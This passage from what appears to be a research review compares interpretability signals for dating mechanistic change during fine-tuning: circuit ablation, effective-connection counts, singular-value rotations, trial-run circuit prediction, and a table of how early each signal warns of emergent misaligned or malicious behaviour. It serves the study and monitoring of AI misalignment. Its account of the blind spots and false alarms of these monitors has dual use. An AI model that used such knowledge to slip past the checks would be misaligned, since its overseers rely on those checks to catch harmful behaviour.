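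The model may have moved the computation elsewhere, or it may have added a backup that makes the old circuit unnecessary. Ablating the old and new components together would help distinguish these two explanations. Circuit comparisons also need controls. In the same study, removing a small circuit did no more damage on a multiple-choice task about colours than removing the same number of random components.

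Other before-and-after comparisons point toward reuse, but less clearly than they seem to. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits needed for a range of tasks. In most cases, the effective number of connections carrying the behaviour also fell, to 0.76 of its starting value. If the connections have effects $a_1, a_2, \dots$, this number is

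$$N = \frac{(\sum_i a_i)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

Four equal effects give $N = 4$. If one triples and the others stay the same, $N$ falls to 3, even though the circuit has the same connections as before. Uneven strengthening can therefore cause a fall of this size.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared weights directly. They split each weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, where each pair has a strength called a singular value. In models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuning multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor and rotated the input and output directions in nearly the same way. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning preserves the structure built during pretraining.

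Any small change to a matrix tends to produce that kind of rotation, however. Let $E$ be the change, written in terms of the old directions, and let $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ be two singular values. To first order, the rotations that mix directions $i$ and $j$ on the two sides differ by only

$$\frac{E_{ij} - E_{ji}}{\sigma_i + \sigma_j},$$

while each rotation can be large if $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are close together. The matching rotations may show only that fine-tuning changed the weights slightly. A slight change in weights can still redirect a head to new inputs.

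*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to predict the circuit that a fine-tuned model will use by running a trial with 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. For the Mary-and-John task in Mistral-7B, the predicted circuit contained mechanisms that the base model lacked. Smaller trial updates gave predictions that overlapped more with the components that mattered after full fine-tuning. If this holds more widely, a developer could identify which heads to watch before the main run begins, and dating a change by ablation would take less compute. However, the trial predicts only the final circuit, so it can't show at which step each component takes over.

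### Cost, prior knowledge and timing

The signals differ greatly in what a developer has to know and compute beforehand:

| Signal | Cost at each checkpoint | Prior knowledge needed | Timing in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or gradient norm | Almost none | None | Gradient norm peaked before misaligned behaviour |
| Hallucination scores | Generating and grading answers | A behaviour that gives warning | Led malice by 6–7 or 18–22 checkpoints on medical data; false alarm on mathematics |
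| Trait directions | 115 prompts | Relevant traits and graded earlier runs | Usually the same checkpoint as misaligned behaviour |
| Persistent homology | Running a set of prompts and comparing the activations | A suitable set of prompts | Early peak, at a time that depends on the model |
| Circuit extraction | Causal effects of many components or connections | A task with suitable test prompts | Can date the mechanism itself, within the checkpoint spacing |
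| Susceptibilities | A sampling run | Data and a component or loss to observe | Measured at one checkpoint only |
| LLC | Thousands of gradient steps | A dataset and sampler settings | No published series |

The LLC's main attraction is still that it requires little prior knowledge, whereas trait directions and hallucination scores work only for failures that somebody has anticipated. Loss and gradient norm require even less, but they mostly track how fast the model learns its training task. Because the circuit studies and the misalignment studies used different runs, every lead or lag in the table is relative to a change in behaviour, not a change in mechanism.
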